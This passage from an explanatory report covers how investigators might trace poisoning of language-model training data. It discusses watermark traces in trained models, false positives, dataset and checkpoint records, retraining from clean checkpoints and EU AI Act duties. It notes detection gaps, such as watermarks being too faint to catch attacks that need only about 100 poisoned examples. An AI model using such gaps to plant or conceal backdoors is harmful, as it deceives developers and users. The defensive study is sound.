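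More recent watermarks also leave traces in models trained on watermarked text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 2,000 to 2,400 worked solutions to maths problems, which a larger model had generated with a watermark. They did this separately for three watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, and all three left clear traces. They tested for these traces with access to the trained model's weights and the solutions it had trained on, which makes detection much easier.

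These tests can also produce false positives against innocent developers. When Sander and colleagues counted tokens whose context already appeared in the watermarked prompt, a model that had never trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, because a model can copy favoured tokens from the prompt. Excluding those tokens raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for a model with no such training.

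*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a second source of error. Watermarked text contains unusually many favoured tokens, so a model that writes much like the watermarked one will often predict the same tokens even if it was never trained on that text. Sander and colleagues deliberately used two models with different pretraining data, so their false-alarm check may not cover suspect models that closely resemble the watermarked one. A tester could reduce this risk by running the same test on a similar model known not to have been trained on the watermarked text.

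In a poisoning investigation, such traces could show that a developer trained a model on a particular system's outputs, but not whether those outputs were malicious. They are also too faint to reveal a typical attack. These experiments used at least about 1,000 watermarked examples, while Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned ones.

Scanning the dataset itself might work better if the attacker used a watermarked service to write long poisoned answers, because the service's operator could detect the watermark in them. But many contributors use AI for legitimate reasons, so an investigator would still have to read the flagged examples to find the poisoned ones.

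### Records for datasets, models and files

Watermarks help little in tracing poison to its source. Tracing it requires records of where the data and the model came from. The case for keeping such records also rests mainly on reasoning about how they work rather than on measured results.

| Record | What it could reveal after a poisoning | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset history: who added or changed each example, and when | Other examples from the same source, and the models that used them | Poison from a contributor whom nobody suspects |
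| Signed checkpoint: a saved copy of the model with the developer's digital signature | Whether someone altered the copy after the developer signed it | Poison that was already in the model |
| Content credentials: a signed account of how someone made and edited a file | Which tool produced the file, and any recorded edits | A backdoor in that tool |

All three records can be accurate even when the system is poisoned, just as a poisoned official release still has the correct hash. Content credentials are also weak for text because anyone can copy the words into a new file without the credentials.

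Records of who contributed the data become useful once someone has found the first bad example. In Super-NaturalInstructions, a maintainer could use the GitHub history to list every task from the same contributor. To find any accomplices, the maintainer could also look for accounts that submitted similar material at about the same time.

A developer who has kept earlier checkpoints also needs a record of the order in which the model saw its data, to know which checkpoints are clean. If pretraining had ten equal stages and all the poisoned documents entered in the eighth, the developer could remove them, return to the seventh checkpoint and repeat the last three tenths of pretraining, followed by instruction tuning. Without the record, the developer might have to restart pretraining.

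The record helps less if the poison entered throughout pretraining or if much of it remains undiscovered. For a T5 model with poisoned instruction data, the most useful record may be the hash of Google's original weights, which confirms that the developer is starting again from the right file.

### Legal duties

The main EU rules are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. Article 15 addresses poisoning directly by requiring high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. High-risk systems include many used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not every chatbot or translation model.

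Under the 2024 text, both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *TextSeal* gives the same date for the marking duty and cites the March 2026 second draft of a European Commission code of practice on marking. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties and giving generative systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking duty. Whether either duty applies to a system in December 2026 therefore depends on its type, when it came onto the market and which of those changes became law.

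The two duties are also separate. A provider could fully meet Article 50's marking duty with a backdoored model, because that duty concerns only whether others can recognize the output as artificial.
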